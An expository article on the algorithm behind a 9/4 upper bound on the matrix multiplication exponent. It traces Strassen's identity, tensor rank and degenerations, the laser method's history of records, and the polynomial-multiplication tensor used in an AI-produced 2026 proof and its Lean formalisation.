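# The algorithm behind the 9/4 upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent

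## What the exponent measures and where the 9/4 bound comes from

Matrix multiplication combines two square tables of numbers into a third. Its exponent, ω, measures how fast the work grows with the size of the tables. It is the smallest number such that, for every ε above 0, some algorithm multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^(ω+ε) arithmetic operations. The textbook method gives an exponent of 3. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its internal AI models that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The best earlier method gave 2.371177.

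The new bound starts from the tensor of polynomial multiplication. A tensor here is a three-dimensional array of coefficients that records a multiplication problem. Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes only a + b − 1 multiplications of numbers, whereas the direct method takes ab. Two decompositions then break the tensor into smaller pieces. Both are degenerations, which are conversions that become exact only in a limit. One converts two equal polynomial products into a longer and a shorter one. The other turns one long product into three short ones, and the shortest pieces are already matrix products. The pieces still share an input, so a separation step makes them independent. The original analysis uses Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to work out how much matrix multiplication this yields. This theory replaces the search for the best chain of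 conversions with a system of numerical inequalities, so the analysis proves that fast algorithms exist without writing one down.

### From seven products to an exponent

Each of the n² entries of a matrix product is a sum of n products, so the textbook method makes n³ multiplications and almost as many additions. Any algorithm has to produce all n² entries, which rules out an exponent below 2. Many researchers expected 2 to be the true value, as Maier (2026) recalls in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The first step down from 3 came in 1969, when Strassen found that seven multiplications are enough for two 2-by-2 matrices A and B, where the textbook method uses eight:

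```
M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂) B₁₁
M₃ = A₁₁ (B₁₂ − B₂₂)
M₄ = A₂₂ (B₂₁ − B₁₁)
M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂) B₂₂
M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇      C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅
C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄                C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆
```

The easiest entry to check is C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅. The sum expands to A₁₁B₁₂ − A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, and the two middle terms cancel, leaving the first row of A times the second column of B.

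In every product the A-term is on the left and the B-term is on the right, and the cancellations never require swapping them. The identity therefore still holds when the entries are themselves matrices, where the order of multiplication matters. Two large n-by-n matrices can each be split into four blocks and multiplied using seven products of half-size matrices. Each of those products can be computed with the same identity, and so on down to single numbers.

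The identity contains 18 additions and subtractions, each on blocks with n²/4 entries, so the total number of operations T(n) satisfies

T(n) = 7·T(n/2) + 18·(n/2)².

Each level of the recursion has seven times as many subproblems as the level above it, and each block has a quarter as many entries. The number of additions therefore grows by a factor of 7/4 per level, so the lowest levels account for most of the operations. After log₂ n halvings, there are 7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7) multiplications of single numbers, or about n^2.81.

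Only the number of multiplications matters for ω. If Strassen's identity needed 18,000 additions instead of 18, the algorithm would be useless at any practical size, but its exponent would be the same. Davie and Stothers (2013) give the general form of the recursion in *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication*: an identity that multiplies two m-by-m matrices with r products yields ω ≤ log r / log m, and all other operations affect only constants that depend on m alone.

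Researchers can therefore look for fast algorithms for huge matrices by finding good identities on small ones. The MIT computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams explained in Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) that a person can hardly look at a 100-by-100 matrix and think of the best algorithm, but a fast algorithm for small matrices leads to a fast one for large matrices. Direct work on small cases soon reaches its limits, though. 2-by-2 matrices need at least seven multiplications, and even the 3-by-3 case is not fully solved. Most of the progress after 1969 came from more indirect methods, which require tensors to describe.

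### Tensors, rank and restriction

Take the product of two short polynomials:

(a₀ + a₁t)(b₀ + b₁t) = a₀b₀ + (a₀b₁ + a₁b₀)t + a₁b₁t².

The two input polynomials have two coefficients each, and their product has three. The corresponding tensor is a 2-by-2-by-3 array with a 1 in position (i, j, k) if the product aᵢbⱼ contributes to the coefficient of tᵏ and a 0 otherwise, which gives four ones and eight zeros. Its three dimensions are called legs, one for each input and one for the output. Any bilinear map, meaning one that is linear in each input when the other is held fixed, has such an array.

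The rank of a tensor is the least number of scalar multiplications needed to compute its map. Each one multiplies a linear expression in the a's by a linear expression in the b's, and each output is a linear combination of the products. Additions and multiplications by fixed coefficients are not counted. Three multiplications are enough for this tensor, one fewer than if each of the four ones in the array had its own. The products a₀b₀ and a₁b₁ are the first and last coefficients, and subtracting both from (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) gives the middle one. Two multiplications are not enough, because the three outputs are linearly independent.

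The tensor of multiplying an n-by-m matrix by an m-by-p matrix is written ⟨n,m,p⟩. Strassen's identity shows that rank ⟨2,2,2⟩ ≤ 7, where ⟨2,2,2⟩ is a 4-by-4-by-4 array with eight ones. Cases with at least one dimension equal to 1 are simpler and come up often. The tensor ⟨1,1,p⟩ represents multiplying a vector by a number, ⟨1,m,1⟩ represents the inner product of two vectors, and ⟨n,1,p⟩ represents multiplying each entry of one vector by each entry of another.

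*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) defines ω through rank, as the infimum of all τ for which ⟨n,n,n⟩ has rank of order n^τ. By the recursion above, this equals the exponent defined by counting all operations.

Rank is a special case of a more general comparison between tensors. A tensor S restricts to a tensor T when linear maps on the three legs of S turn it into T. Problem T can then be solved by preparing the inputs and recombining the outputs of problem S, with no further multiplications. If ⟨r⟩ denotes the tensor of r independent scalar multiplications, then T has rank at most r exactly when ⟨r⟩ restricts to T. Restriction is thus a form of reduction between problems, and a proof of a bound on ω can use intermediate tensors that look nothing like matrix multiplication. Most of the 9/4 proof deals with such tensors.

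### Saving a multiplication in the limit

Suppose that in the polynomial example nobody needs the coefficient of t². Only two outputs remain, a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ + a₁b₀. The rank is still three, so dropping an output has saved nothing. Now choose a small number ε and compute just two products, a₀b₀ and (a₀ + εa₁)(b₀ + εb₁). Subtract the first from the second and divide by ε:

[(a₀ + εa₁)(b₀ + εb₁) − a₀b₀] / ε = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + εa₁b₁.

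The error term εa₁b₁ vanishes as ε goes to 0, so in the limit two multiplications replace three. This kind of conversion is called a degeneration, which is a restriction whose linear maps may depend on ε and which produces the target as ε goes to 0. We write S ⊵ T when S degenerates to T. Border rank is defined like rank, but with degenerations in place of restrictions. The truncated product above has border rank 2.

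The saving can be much larger. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, writes out the limit for the tensor on which Strassen built his laser method. This tensor has q outputs, a₀bᵢ + aᵢb₀ for i from 1 to q, and computing them directly takes 2q products. Computing them as a limit takes q + 1 products, one product (a₀ + εaᵢ)(b₀ + εbᵢ) for each output and a single a₀b₀ that is subtracted from each of these.

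On a real computer, dividing by a tiny ε would let rounding errors swamp the result. This does not matter for ω, because the same calculation can be done exactly by treating ε as a formal variable, computing with polynomials in ε, and reading off the coefficient of the right power. The exact method requires extra multiplications, which Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) count in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. If the limit involves dividing by ε^d, then in an N-fold nested version of the problem the answer is the coefficient of ε^(dN), and there are (dN + 1)(dN + 2)/2 ways for powers of ε on the three legs to add up to dN. Each way requires one run of the faster computation. The overhead therefore grows like N², while the gain from using an identity with fewer multiplications grows exponentially in N. Taking the N-th root gives the number of multiplications per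 level, and the effect of the overhead on this number disappears as N grows.

An upper bound on border rank is therefore as good as one on rank for bounding ω. This is why so much of the subject consists of degenerations, which are far more plentiful than exact identities and don't worsen the resulting bound.

### Many products at once

The tensor product S ⊗ T nests one problem inside another. If S represents polynomial multiplication and T represents matrix multiplication, S ⊗ T represents multiplication of polynomials whose coefficients are matrices. The tensor product of two matrix multiplication tensors is another matrix multiplication tensor, ⟨n,m,p⟩ ⊗ ⟨n′,m′,p′⟩ = ⟨nn′,mm′,pp′⟩, because block matrices multiply block by block. Strassen's recursion is the repeated tensor product of ⟨2,2,2⟩ with itself.

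Nested copies of a tensor T can need fewer multiplications per level than a single copy. The asymptotic rank of T measures this as the limit, as N grows, of the N-th root of the rank of T ⊗ T ⊗ … ⊗ T with N factors. Doğan and colleagues define ω as the base-2 logarithm of the asymptotic rank of ⟨2,2,2⟩, the tensor for the 2-by-2 matrix product. One such product takes seven multiplications, and nesting cannot bring the number per level below four, because each matrix has four entries. A bound of 9/4 on ω means that, in the limit, nesting brings the number per level down to at most 2^(9/4), about 4.76.

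Rectangular matrix products also give bounds on ω. Permuting the three legs of a tensor doesn't change its rank, so ⟨n,m,p⟩, ⟨m,p,n⟩ and ⟨p,n,m⟩ all have the same rank. Their tensor product is the square ⟨nmp,nmp,nmp⟩. If ⟨n,m,p⟩ has border rank at most r, then the square tensor has border rank at most r³, and so (nmp)^(ω/3) ≤ r, which depends on the matrix dimensions only through their product nmp.

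The direct sum S ⊕ T places two problems side by side with nothing in common, neither an input nor an output. One might expect two unrelated problems to cost the sum of their separate costs. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage found that in the limit they can cost much less, and that even a bundle of unrelated matrix products yields a bound on ω. His asymptotic sum inequality gives each product in the bundle a weight, its volume raised to the power ω/3, and the weights together cannot exceed the border rank of the bundle. As a formula:

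if ⟨n₁,m₁,p₁⟩ ⊕ … ⊕ ⟨nₖ,mₖ,pₖ⟩ has border rank at most r, then (n₁m₁p₁)^(ω/3) + … + (nₖmₖpₖ)^(ω/3) ≤ r.

Schönhage's example, which Li quotes in general form, combines an unrelated inner product with the table of products of each entry of one vector with each entry of another. Computed separately, the table for two vectors of length 4 takes 16 multiplications and an inner product of length 9 takes nine. Together they have border rank 17, so the inner product adds only one multiplication. The inequality becomes 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17, and solving it numerically gives ω below 2.55.

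Why a heap of unrelated small products should help with one large product is less obvious. Doğan and colleagues give a short argument for the case that their version of the 9/4 proof needs, a bundle of a copies of ⟨b,b,b⟩:

1. Nest the bundle inside itself N times. The result is a^N independent products of matrices of size b^N.
2. Take a much larger matrix product and cut each matrix into a 2^M-by-2^M grid of blocks of size b^N. A fast algorithm for the grid needs about 2^(Mω) products of blocks, and those block products are independent of one another.
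3. Choose M so that 2^(Mω) is about a^N. The bundle then supplies exactly the block products that the grid algorithm calls for, and together they multiply matrices of size 2^M·b^N.
4. By the definition of ω, that product costs at least about (2^M·b^N)^ω, which is a^N·b^(Nω). The N-th root gives a·b^ω as a lower bound on the asymptotic rank of the bundle.

Step 2 uses the best possible matrix multiplication algorithm. Nobody knows what that algorithm is, but the argument needs only its exponent. The October proof uses the same kind of reasoning on a larger scale, drawing conclusions from an algorithm that nobody has written down.

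Schönhage's inequality requires the matrix products to be independent. Multiplying the same matrix A by B and by C is not a direct sum, since both products use A. Tensors that share their first leg in this way form a partial direct sum, and the inequality does not apply to them as they stand. Tensors that can be computed with few multiplications tend to break up into such overlapping matrix products. The laser method, which produced every record from 1986 until the autumn of 2026, and the polynomial construction both start from a tensor of this kind, and they differ most in how they handle the overlap.

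### The October manuscripts and the November paper

OpenAI made its proof public on 6 October 2026. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of results from an internal frontier model, and the company placed the manuscripts in a GitHub repository. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in the initial release, in 372 families of related problems. Matrix multiplication is family 107.

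Li lists three upper-bound preprints in order, ending with the one that proved the 9/4 bound. The first improved the old record only slightly, through a technically involved refinement of the laser method. The second took a different approach and reached ω < 2.258. Its main test object was the product of polynomials with all powers from t³ upwards discarded, a tensor that specialists had known for decades as the smallest member of the Coppersmith–Winograd family. The third, *An Upper Bound of 9/4 for the Matrix Multiplication Exponent*, kept the full polynomial product, which lowered the bound to 2.25.

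Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, dates the bound of 2.258 to September and the bound of 9/4 to October, both over the complex numbers. The 9/4 manuscript's identifier, as given in the references of *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026), includes the date 2 October. The manuscript became public on 6 October.

The manuscript, 13 pages long by Xie's account, left out two things that other authors soon supplied. One was the algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit recursive algorithm that uses integer arithmetic throughout, and Amir Shpilka gave another constructive proof.

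The other was the choice of number system. A field is a system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the complex numbers or the remainders modulo a prime, and ω could in principle differ from one field to the next. Lü (2026), in *Polynomial Separation of a Shared Tensor Leg and Matrix Multiplication*, found a new argument for the separation step that works over every infinite field, and checked that the remaining steps still work in positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. On 22 October Amanov and colleagues published a version of the whole proof for every field. Doğan and colleagues followed on 9 November with a proof that replaces the asymptotic spectrum with an older notion, tensor value. They also credit Yuval Filmus with a separate proof that uses tensor value and recovers the bounds for both rectangular and square matrices.

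The 111-page paper *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, released on 24 November, proves that no algorithm has an exponent below 9/4. This new lower bound matches the existing upper bound, so ω = 9/4 exactly over every field. The algorithm behind the upper bound came earlier, although reports often treat this paper as the source of the 9/4 bound. Zhou traces the upper bound to the polynomial-multiplication approach of September and October and the work that extended it to arbitrary fields, and credits the November manuscripts with constructing what a lower bound needs. Maier divides the credit in the same way, and neither describes another upper-bound construction in the November paper. The method for multiplying matrices in about n^(9/4) operations is therefore in the October manuscript and the papers that rework it.

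### The Lean proofs

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Much of OpenAI's release has not been checked this way. The repository's notes include a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", which Fortnow repeats at the top of the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Family 107 has been formalised. Xie records a Lean proof of ω ≤ 9/4 that defines the exponent using straight-line programs, which are fixed lists of arithmetic steps without branches or loops.

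Lean's kernel can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people take it to mean, so the definition of the exponent deserves attention. Maier read the file containing the definition for the November theorem and found it short and readable. The definition covers programs that may use constants, inputs, addition, subtraction and multiplication, and each operation counts as one unit. Every output must equal the matching entry of the matrix product as an exact polynomial identity, so a program that is right only for most inputs does not qualify. The exponent is the infimum of the achievable growth rates, and the theorem is that it equals 9/4 over every field. Because this is an equality, the Lean proof includes the upper bound, and for more fields than the October manuscript covered.

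The formal statement omits two parts of the November manuscript. The first is division, which the manuscript allows and the Lean programs do not. This difference does not change the exponent over infinite fields, where Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions. The second is an explicit lower bound for each fixed matrix size, which does not affect the upper bound.

At the end of November, Maier wrote that nobody had reported an independent run of the check. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof of the exact exponent from its source files, using Lean's standard mathematical library and none of OpenAI's build scripts (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). The proof has 592 modules and 257,771 lines. Two kernels, one written in C++ and the other in Rust, accepted it, and Go Check Yourself found no steps left unproved and no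 axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Outside OpenAI, Doğan and colleagues at LMU Munich also published a Lean proof of the bound alongside their paper. It uses a different argument, which replaces the spectral part of the original with tensor value and needs only the special case of Schönhage's inequality set out above.

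## How the laser method reached 2.371 and what it loses

Strassen's laser method of 1986 extracts independent matrix products from a tensor made of overlapping ones. It has four steps:

1. Take a tensor of low border rank and divide the variables on each leg into groups, so that the tensor splits into blocks. Each block uses one group from each leg and is a small matrix product.
2. Raise the tensor to a high power N. The border rank grows at most to its own N-th power. Every block of the new tensor is a tensor product of N small blocks, so it is again a matrix product, and a much larger one.
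3. Set groups of variables to zero, or scale them so that they vanish in a limit, until no two remaining blocks share a group on any leg.
4. Apply Schönhage's inequality to the blocks that survive.

Setting variables to zero requires no multiplications, so computing all the remaining blocks together takes no more multiplications than computing the whole power. The bound on ω depends on how many blocks remain after the third step.

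### Strassen's tensor

Strassen's own example takes a vector x of length n and does two things with it. It multiplies x by a number y₀, and it forms the inner product of x with a second vector y:

xᵢy₀ for i from 1 to n, and x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ.

This is the tensor of border rank n + 1 from the discussion of limits above, with its legs permuted so that the shared leg comes first. Both blocks use x, so it is the partial direct sum ⟨n,1,1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,n,1⟩.

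If the blocks were independent, Schönhage's inequality would give 2·n^(ω/3) ≤ n + 1. For n = 4 that would put ω below 2, which is impossible. Zeroing one of the two blocks is allowed, but it only gives n^(ω/3) ≤ n + 1, which is weaker than the trivial bound ω ≤ 3.

In the square of Strassen's tensor, x becomes an n-by-n matrix X. Of the four blocks, one computes Xy and another computes Xᵀy′, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. These two blocks overlap in X, but the overlap can't be used to combine them, because the same index numbers the rows in one block and the columns in the other. Two products Xy and Xy′ would combine into a single larger product, X times a matrix with two columns. Li presents the laser method as Strassen's way around this mismatch, which Coppersmith and Winograd later described explicitly.

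Strassen multiplies the N-th power of the tensor by the N-th powers of its two cyclic permutations. The product has border rank at most (n + 1)^(3N). Each of the three powers has 2^N blocks, one for each way of making N choices between two options. Three numbers i, j and k, each from 1 to 2^N, therefore label each of the 8^N blocks of the product, and every block is a matrix product of volume n^(3N).

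Each version has a shared leg, where its choice does not affect which variables are used. The shared leg is different for each version, so the variables used on any leg depend on only two of the three numbers. The groups on the first leg have labels (i, j), those on the second (j, k) and those on the third (k, i). Each leg has 4^N groups, so at most 4^N blocks can survive.

Strassen keeps the blocks for which i + j + k equals a fixed number ℓ. Any two of the labels then determine the third, so no two of these blocks share a group. To remove the rest, he scales the variables by powers of ε so that block (i, j, k) acquires the factor

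ε^((i + j + k − ℓ)²).

This is possible because the expanded square contains only terms that depend on one or two labels, and some leg carries each pair. As ε goes to 0, only the blocks with exponent zero remain. For ℓ = 3·2^(N−1) + 1 there are exactly 3·4^(N−1) of them, three quarters of the maximum. Schönhage's inequality then gives

3·4^(N−1)·n^(Nω) ≤ (n + 1)^(3N).

Taking N-th roots and letting N grow leaves 4·n^ω ≤ (n + 1)³, or

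ω ≤ log((n + 1)³/4) / log n.

The best choice is n = 5, where the right-hand side is log 54 / log 5, just under 2.479. Both n = 4 and n = 6 give slightly more than 2.48.

### Two thirds of the entropy

The cube root of Strassen's inequality shows what each factor of the power contributes:

2^(2/3)·n^(ω/3) ≤ n + 1.

A free choice between two blocks has one bit of entropy, but it contributes a factor of only 2^(2/3), or two thirds of a bit.

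The same fraction appears for any partial direct sum. Suppose the blocks have volumes v₁, v₂ and so on, and occur among the N factors with frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on. There are about 2^(N·H(p)) ways to arrange them, where H(p) = −Σ pₕ log₂ pₕ is the entropy of the choice. The three permuted versions together have about 2^(3N·H(p)) blocks. Each leg registers the choices of only two versions, so it has about 2^(2N·H(p)) groups, and each group can serve at most one survivor. If the tensor has border rank r, the resulting inequality is

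(2/3)·H(p) + (ω/3)·Σ pₕ log₂ vₕ ≤ log₂ r.

If the overlapping blocks had combined into larger matrix products, the entropy would have had the coefficient ω/3. For Strassen's tensor, Li compares the inequality that the laser method proves, 2²·n^ω ≤ (n + 1)³, with the hoped-for inequality, 2^ω·n^ω ≤ (n + 1)³. Since ω is at least 2, the hoped-for inequality is stronger unless ω = 2. The separation step of the 9/4 proof achieves the coefficient ω/3, which lowers the bound from the same tensor to about 2.321.

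### Choosing the survivors by hashing

Strassen's selection rule relies on the regular pattern of his blocks. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd replaced it with a random one that works for many more tensors. Their rule requires numbering the groups on each leg so that the three numbers for each block add up to the same constant P. In the N-th power, each group's label is a list of N numbers, and the three lists I, J and K for a block add up to P in every position.

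Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2024) set out the procedure in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*. It starts by fixing how often each kind of block should occur among the N factors and zeroing every group whose list has the wrong frequencies. Each remaining group still belongs to some number R of wanted blocks, and at most one of them can stay. The next step chooses a prime M between 100R and 200R and random weights w₀, w₁, …, w_N modulo M. Leaving out the permuted copies, the hash functions are

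```
h_X(I) = 2·(w₁I₁ + … + w_N I_N)
h_Y(J) = 2w₀ + 2·(w₁J₁ + … + w_N J_N)
h_Z(K) = w₀ + w₁(P − K₁) + … + w_N(P − K_N)
```

with all values taken modulo M. For the three groups of any one block, h_X + h_Y = 2h_Z whatever the weights are, so h_Z lies halfway between h_X and h_Y.

The method then uses a set A of remainders in which no three numbers are evenly spaced (among the ordinary integers, {1, 2, 4, 5} is such a set) and zeroes every group whose hash value lies outside A. The three hash values of a surviving block are all in A, and because they are evenly spaced, they must be equal. The first hash lands in A with probability |A|/M, the second then equals it with probability 1/M, and the third must then equal them both.

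Some survivors may still share a group. A given survivor shares a group with fewer than 3R other wanted blocks, each of which also survives with probability 1/M. So we expect fewer than 3 conflicts per 100 survivors, and a little more zeroing removes them.

The procedure is efficient because progression-free sets can be large. Salem–Spencer sets contain at least M·e^(−c√(log M)) of the M remainders, for some constant c. Since M grows exponentially with N, the loss is a factor exponential in √N, which disappears in the limit when we take the N-th root. To leading order, the number of survivors therefore equals its maximum, the number of groups on a leg.

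Li shows that the difference between zeroing and Strassen's scaling has no effect on ω, because in a high power one can turn the scaling into a zeroing while losing only a polynomial factor. The two techniques do keep different numbers of blocks. When the blocks have labels i + j = k, all below some number m, scaling keeps about half as many blocks as there are groups on a leg. Zeroing can't keep any fixed fraction as m grows, because Klaus Roth proved in 1953 that progression-free sets become arbitrarily sparse.

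### The Coppersmith–Winograd tensor

Coppersmith and Winograd also found a better tensor. Each input has a first entry x₀ or y₀, q middle entries, and a last entry x′ or y′. There are q + 2 outputs:

```
x₀y₀
x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀                          for i = 1, …, q
x₀y′ + x₁y₁ + … + x_q y_q + x′y₀
```

For q = 1 these are the coefficients of 1, t and t² in a product of two quadratic polynomials. Computing the outputs term by term takes 3q + 3 multiplications, but the border rank is q + 2, the least possible for q + 2 independent outputs. For q = 6, eight multiplications replace 21 in the limit.

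The tensor has six blocks. Two multiply a number by a vector of length q, one is an inner product of length q, and three are single multiplications. If α is the share of the N factors that use one of the three large blocks, the laser method gives

H((2−α)/3, 2α/3, (1−α)/3) + (ωα/3)·log₂ q ≤ log₂(q + 2)

for every α between 0 and 1, in the form stated by Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014) in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*. The entropy H counts the groups on one leg, and the second term measures the volume of the survivors. For q = 6 the best α is about 0.95, and the bound is ω < 2.3872. At that α the N-th power contains roughly 2^(1.86N) blocks of the right mix, of which about 2^(1.04N) survive.

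### Value and higher powers

Coppersmith and Winograd improved their own bound by starting from the square of the tensor. High powers of the square are also high powers of the original, but Ambainis and colleagues explain that starting from the square allows blocks to be merged. The square has 36 blocks, some of which multiply the same number by different vectors. Two such blocks with vectors of length q merge into one block with a vector of length 2q. The first analysis could keep only one of the two, because they share a group of variables. Regrouping the variables of the square turns the 36 blocks into 15, of which 12 are matrix products.

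The other three are not matrix products, so they have no volume to put into Schönhage's inequality. Coppersmith and Winograd introduced value to replace it. To define the value V_τ(T) of a tensor T, take N copies of T and of each of its two cyclic permutations. Convert their tensor product into independent matrix products, add up the volumes raised to the power τ, and take the 3N-th root. V_τ(T) is the supremum of this number over all N and all conversions. It satisfies

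V_τ(S ⊗ T) ≥ V_τ(S)·V_τ(T) and V_τ(S ⊕ T) ≥ V_τ(S) + V_τ(T),

and if V_τ(T) is at least the asymptotic rank of T, then ω ≤ 3τ.

One can use the laser method recursively by applying it to each awkward block to get a lower bound on its value, then using those bounds to analyze the whole square. With q = 6 this gave ω < 2.3755, published in 1990, and nobody improved on it for twenty years.

The cube gives no better bound, and the fourth power was too laborious to analyse by hand, so Andrew Stothers analysed it by computer in 2010. Vassilevska Williams analysed the eighth power in 2012 and got 2.3729. In 2014, François Le Gall got 2.3728640 from the sixteenth power and 2.3728639 from the thirty-second, a difference only in the seventh decimal place.

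### From 2.3729 to 2.3712

Later records came from wasting fewer blocks. Zeroing depends only on how often each group number occurs, and in high powers different mixes of blocks can have the same frequencies. Hashing then leaves B wanted blocks and mB unwanted ones that share their groups. Earlier authors removed the unwanted blocks one at a time, which left about B/m wanted blocks. Alman and Vassilevska Williams keep a random selection of about B/√m wanted blocks and zero every group that the selection does not use. An unwanted block remains only if all three of its groups belong to selected blocks, which is rare enough for a small correction to fix. This lowered the bound obtained from the thirty-second power to 2.3728596.

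Duan, Wu and Zhou (2022), in *Faster Matrix Multiplication via Asymmetric Hashing*, found another source of waste, which they call combination loss. The recursive analysis first selects large blocks that share no group, then zeroes variables inside each of them. Another block on the same group could have used the zeroed variables, but the first step has already removed that block. Asymmetric hashing recovers part of this loss by letting the large blocks share groups on one leg, provided they end up using different variables there. The eighth power then gives a bound of 2.371866.

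Vassilevska Williams and three co-authors lowered this bound to 2.371552, but their method still had to treat two of the three legs identically. Alman, Duan and colleagues (2024) removed that restriction in *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* and reached 2.371339 in the version published in 2025.

By this point, a proof of a new bound was largely a solution to a numerical optimisation problem. The unknowns are the frequencies of the blocks at every level of the recursion, and any values that satisfy the constraints prove a bound on ω. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, went one recursion level deeper than before, which raised the number of parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. They rewrote the problem so that graphics processors could solve it by gradient descent,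 the method used to train neural networks. This alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097. They then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to modify the optimisation code, which brought the total improvement to 0.000162. A separate check in exact rational arithmetic certified the resulting bound of 2.371177.

*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the successive records. The years are publication years, and some of the results circulated earlier.

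| Year | Authors | Main change | Bound on ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Strassen | laser method | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | new tensor, squared | 2.375477 |
| 2010 | Stothers | fourth power | 2.37369 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | eighth power | 2.3729 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | thirty-second power | 2.3728639 |
| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | random selection after hashing | 2.3728596 |
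| 2023 | Duan and colleagues | asymmetric hashing | 2.371866 |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and co-authors | refined asymmetric hashing | 2.371552 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | no two legs treated alike | 2.371339 |
| 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | deeper recursion, AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 |

Zadeh used the same framework to lower the bound to 2.37115924 in a paper dated 6 October 2026, the day OpenAI released the proof of 9/4. The bound fell by 0.0043 from 1990 to August 2026, and the drop from there to 2.25 is about 28 times as large. Dupont and colleagues had expected only modest further gains from better optimisation and wrote that larger ones would probably need new mathematical ideas.

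### How far the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor could go

Ambainis and colleagues had already proved in 2014 that the approach was nearly exhausted. Their first limit applies to the recursive analysis of the 2nd, 4th, 8th powers and so on, as carried out from Coppersmith and Winograd to Le Gall. This analysis cannot give a bound as low as 2.3725, however high the power, and Le Gall's record was within 0.0004 of that.

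Their second limit covers a wider class of methods. It allows any power of the tensor, any zeroing of groups, and merging of survivors wherever they form a larger matrix product of the kind that occurs in these powers. For q = 5, the value behind most of the records, no such analysis can do better than 2.3078. The proof shows that merging adds at most

((ω − 2)/3)·H((1−α)/2, α, (1−α)/2)

to the left-hand side of the inequality for the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor. The coefficient (ω − 2)/3 is exactly the difference between ω/3 and the 2/3 in Strassen's example. The authors had no construction that reaches 2.3078 and suspected that none exists.

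The second limit depends on q. The table compares it with the bound that the recursive laser method gets from the sixteenth power.

| q | Recursive laser method, sixteenth power | Limit for any power, with merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6312 | 2.2387 |
| 2 | 2.4689 | 2.2540 |
| 3 | 2.4027 | 2.2725 |
| 4 | 2.3794 | 2.2907 |
| 5 | 2.3729 | 2.3078 |
| 6 | 2.3737 | 2.3234 |

Both limits apply only to particular ways of analysing one family of tensors. Duan and colleagues got below 2.3725 because they analysed the blocks of the higher powers differently. Li points out that the 9/4 proof falls outside both frameworks. A more general barrier, called irreversibility, still applies to it. The gap between the two columns is widest at q = 1, where the recursive laser method does worst. OpenAI's September preprint obtained 2.258 from the q = 1 tensor.

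## The polynomial multiplication tensor and its two decompositions

OpenAI's October manuscript replaces the q = 1 tensor with full polynomial products of every size. Write P_{a,b} for the tensor of multiplying a polynomial f with a coefficients by a polynomial g with b coefficients. As an array,

P_{a,b} = Σ eᵢ ⊗ eⱼ ⊗ e_{i+j−1}, summed over i from 1 to a and j from 1 to b.

Here eᵢ ⊗ eⱼ ⊗ eₖ is the array with a single 1 in position (i, j, k), and eᵢ stands for the power x^(i−1). Each term represents the rule x^(i−1)·x^(j−1) = x^(i+j−2) for one pair (i, j). The array has size a × b × (a + b − 1) and contains ab ones.

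### What a polynomial product costs

The product fg has a + b − 1 coefficients, so its values at a + b − 1 different points determine it. Evaluating f and g at fixed points takes only additions and multiplications by constants, and so does interpolation, which recovers the coefficients of fg from its values. The only multiplications that count are the products f(p)·g(p), one for each point p. One of the points can be "infinity", where the value of a polynomial is its leading coefficient. With the points 0, 1 and infinity, this is the method given earlier that uses three multiplications to multiply two polynomials with two coefficients each.

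No method uses fewer than a + b − 1 multiplications, because the a + b − 1 outputs are linearly independent. Nesting doesn't help either, since the N-fold nested problem has (a + b − 1)^N independent outputs. The rank, border rank and asymptotic rank are therefore all a + b − 1, provided the field has enough elements.

Small fields don't have enough evaluation points. The field with two elements has only 0, 1 and infinity, and P_{2,3} already needs four points. Doğan and colleagues get around this by evaluating over the rational functions in ε, since there are infinitely many of these over any field. The linear maps then depend on ε, which a degeneration allows. The interpolation formula holds identically in ε, so there is no error term that has to vanish. So P_{a,b} has border rank a + b − 1 over every field.

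The saving grows with the size of the polynomials. Computing P_{a,a} term by term takes a² multiplications, and evaluation reduces this to 2a − 1. The saving for the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor stays below a factor of 3 however large q is, and Li calls that tensor "hollow" in comparison. The middle coefficients of a polynomial product are each sums over many pairs of inputs. Li suggests that people kept using the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor partly because the laser method had no good way to exploit these sums.

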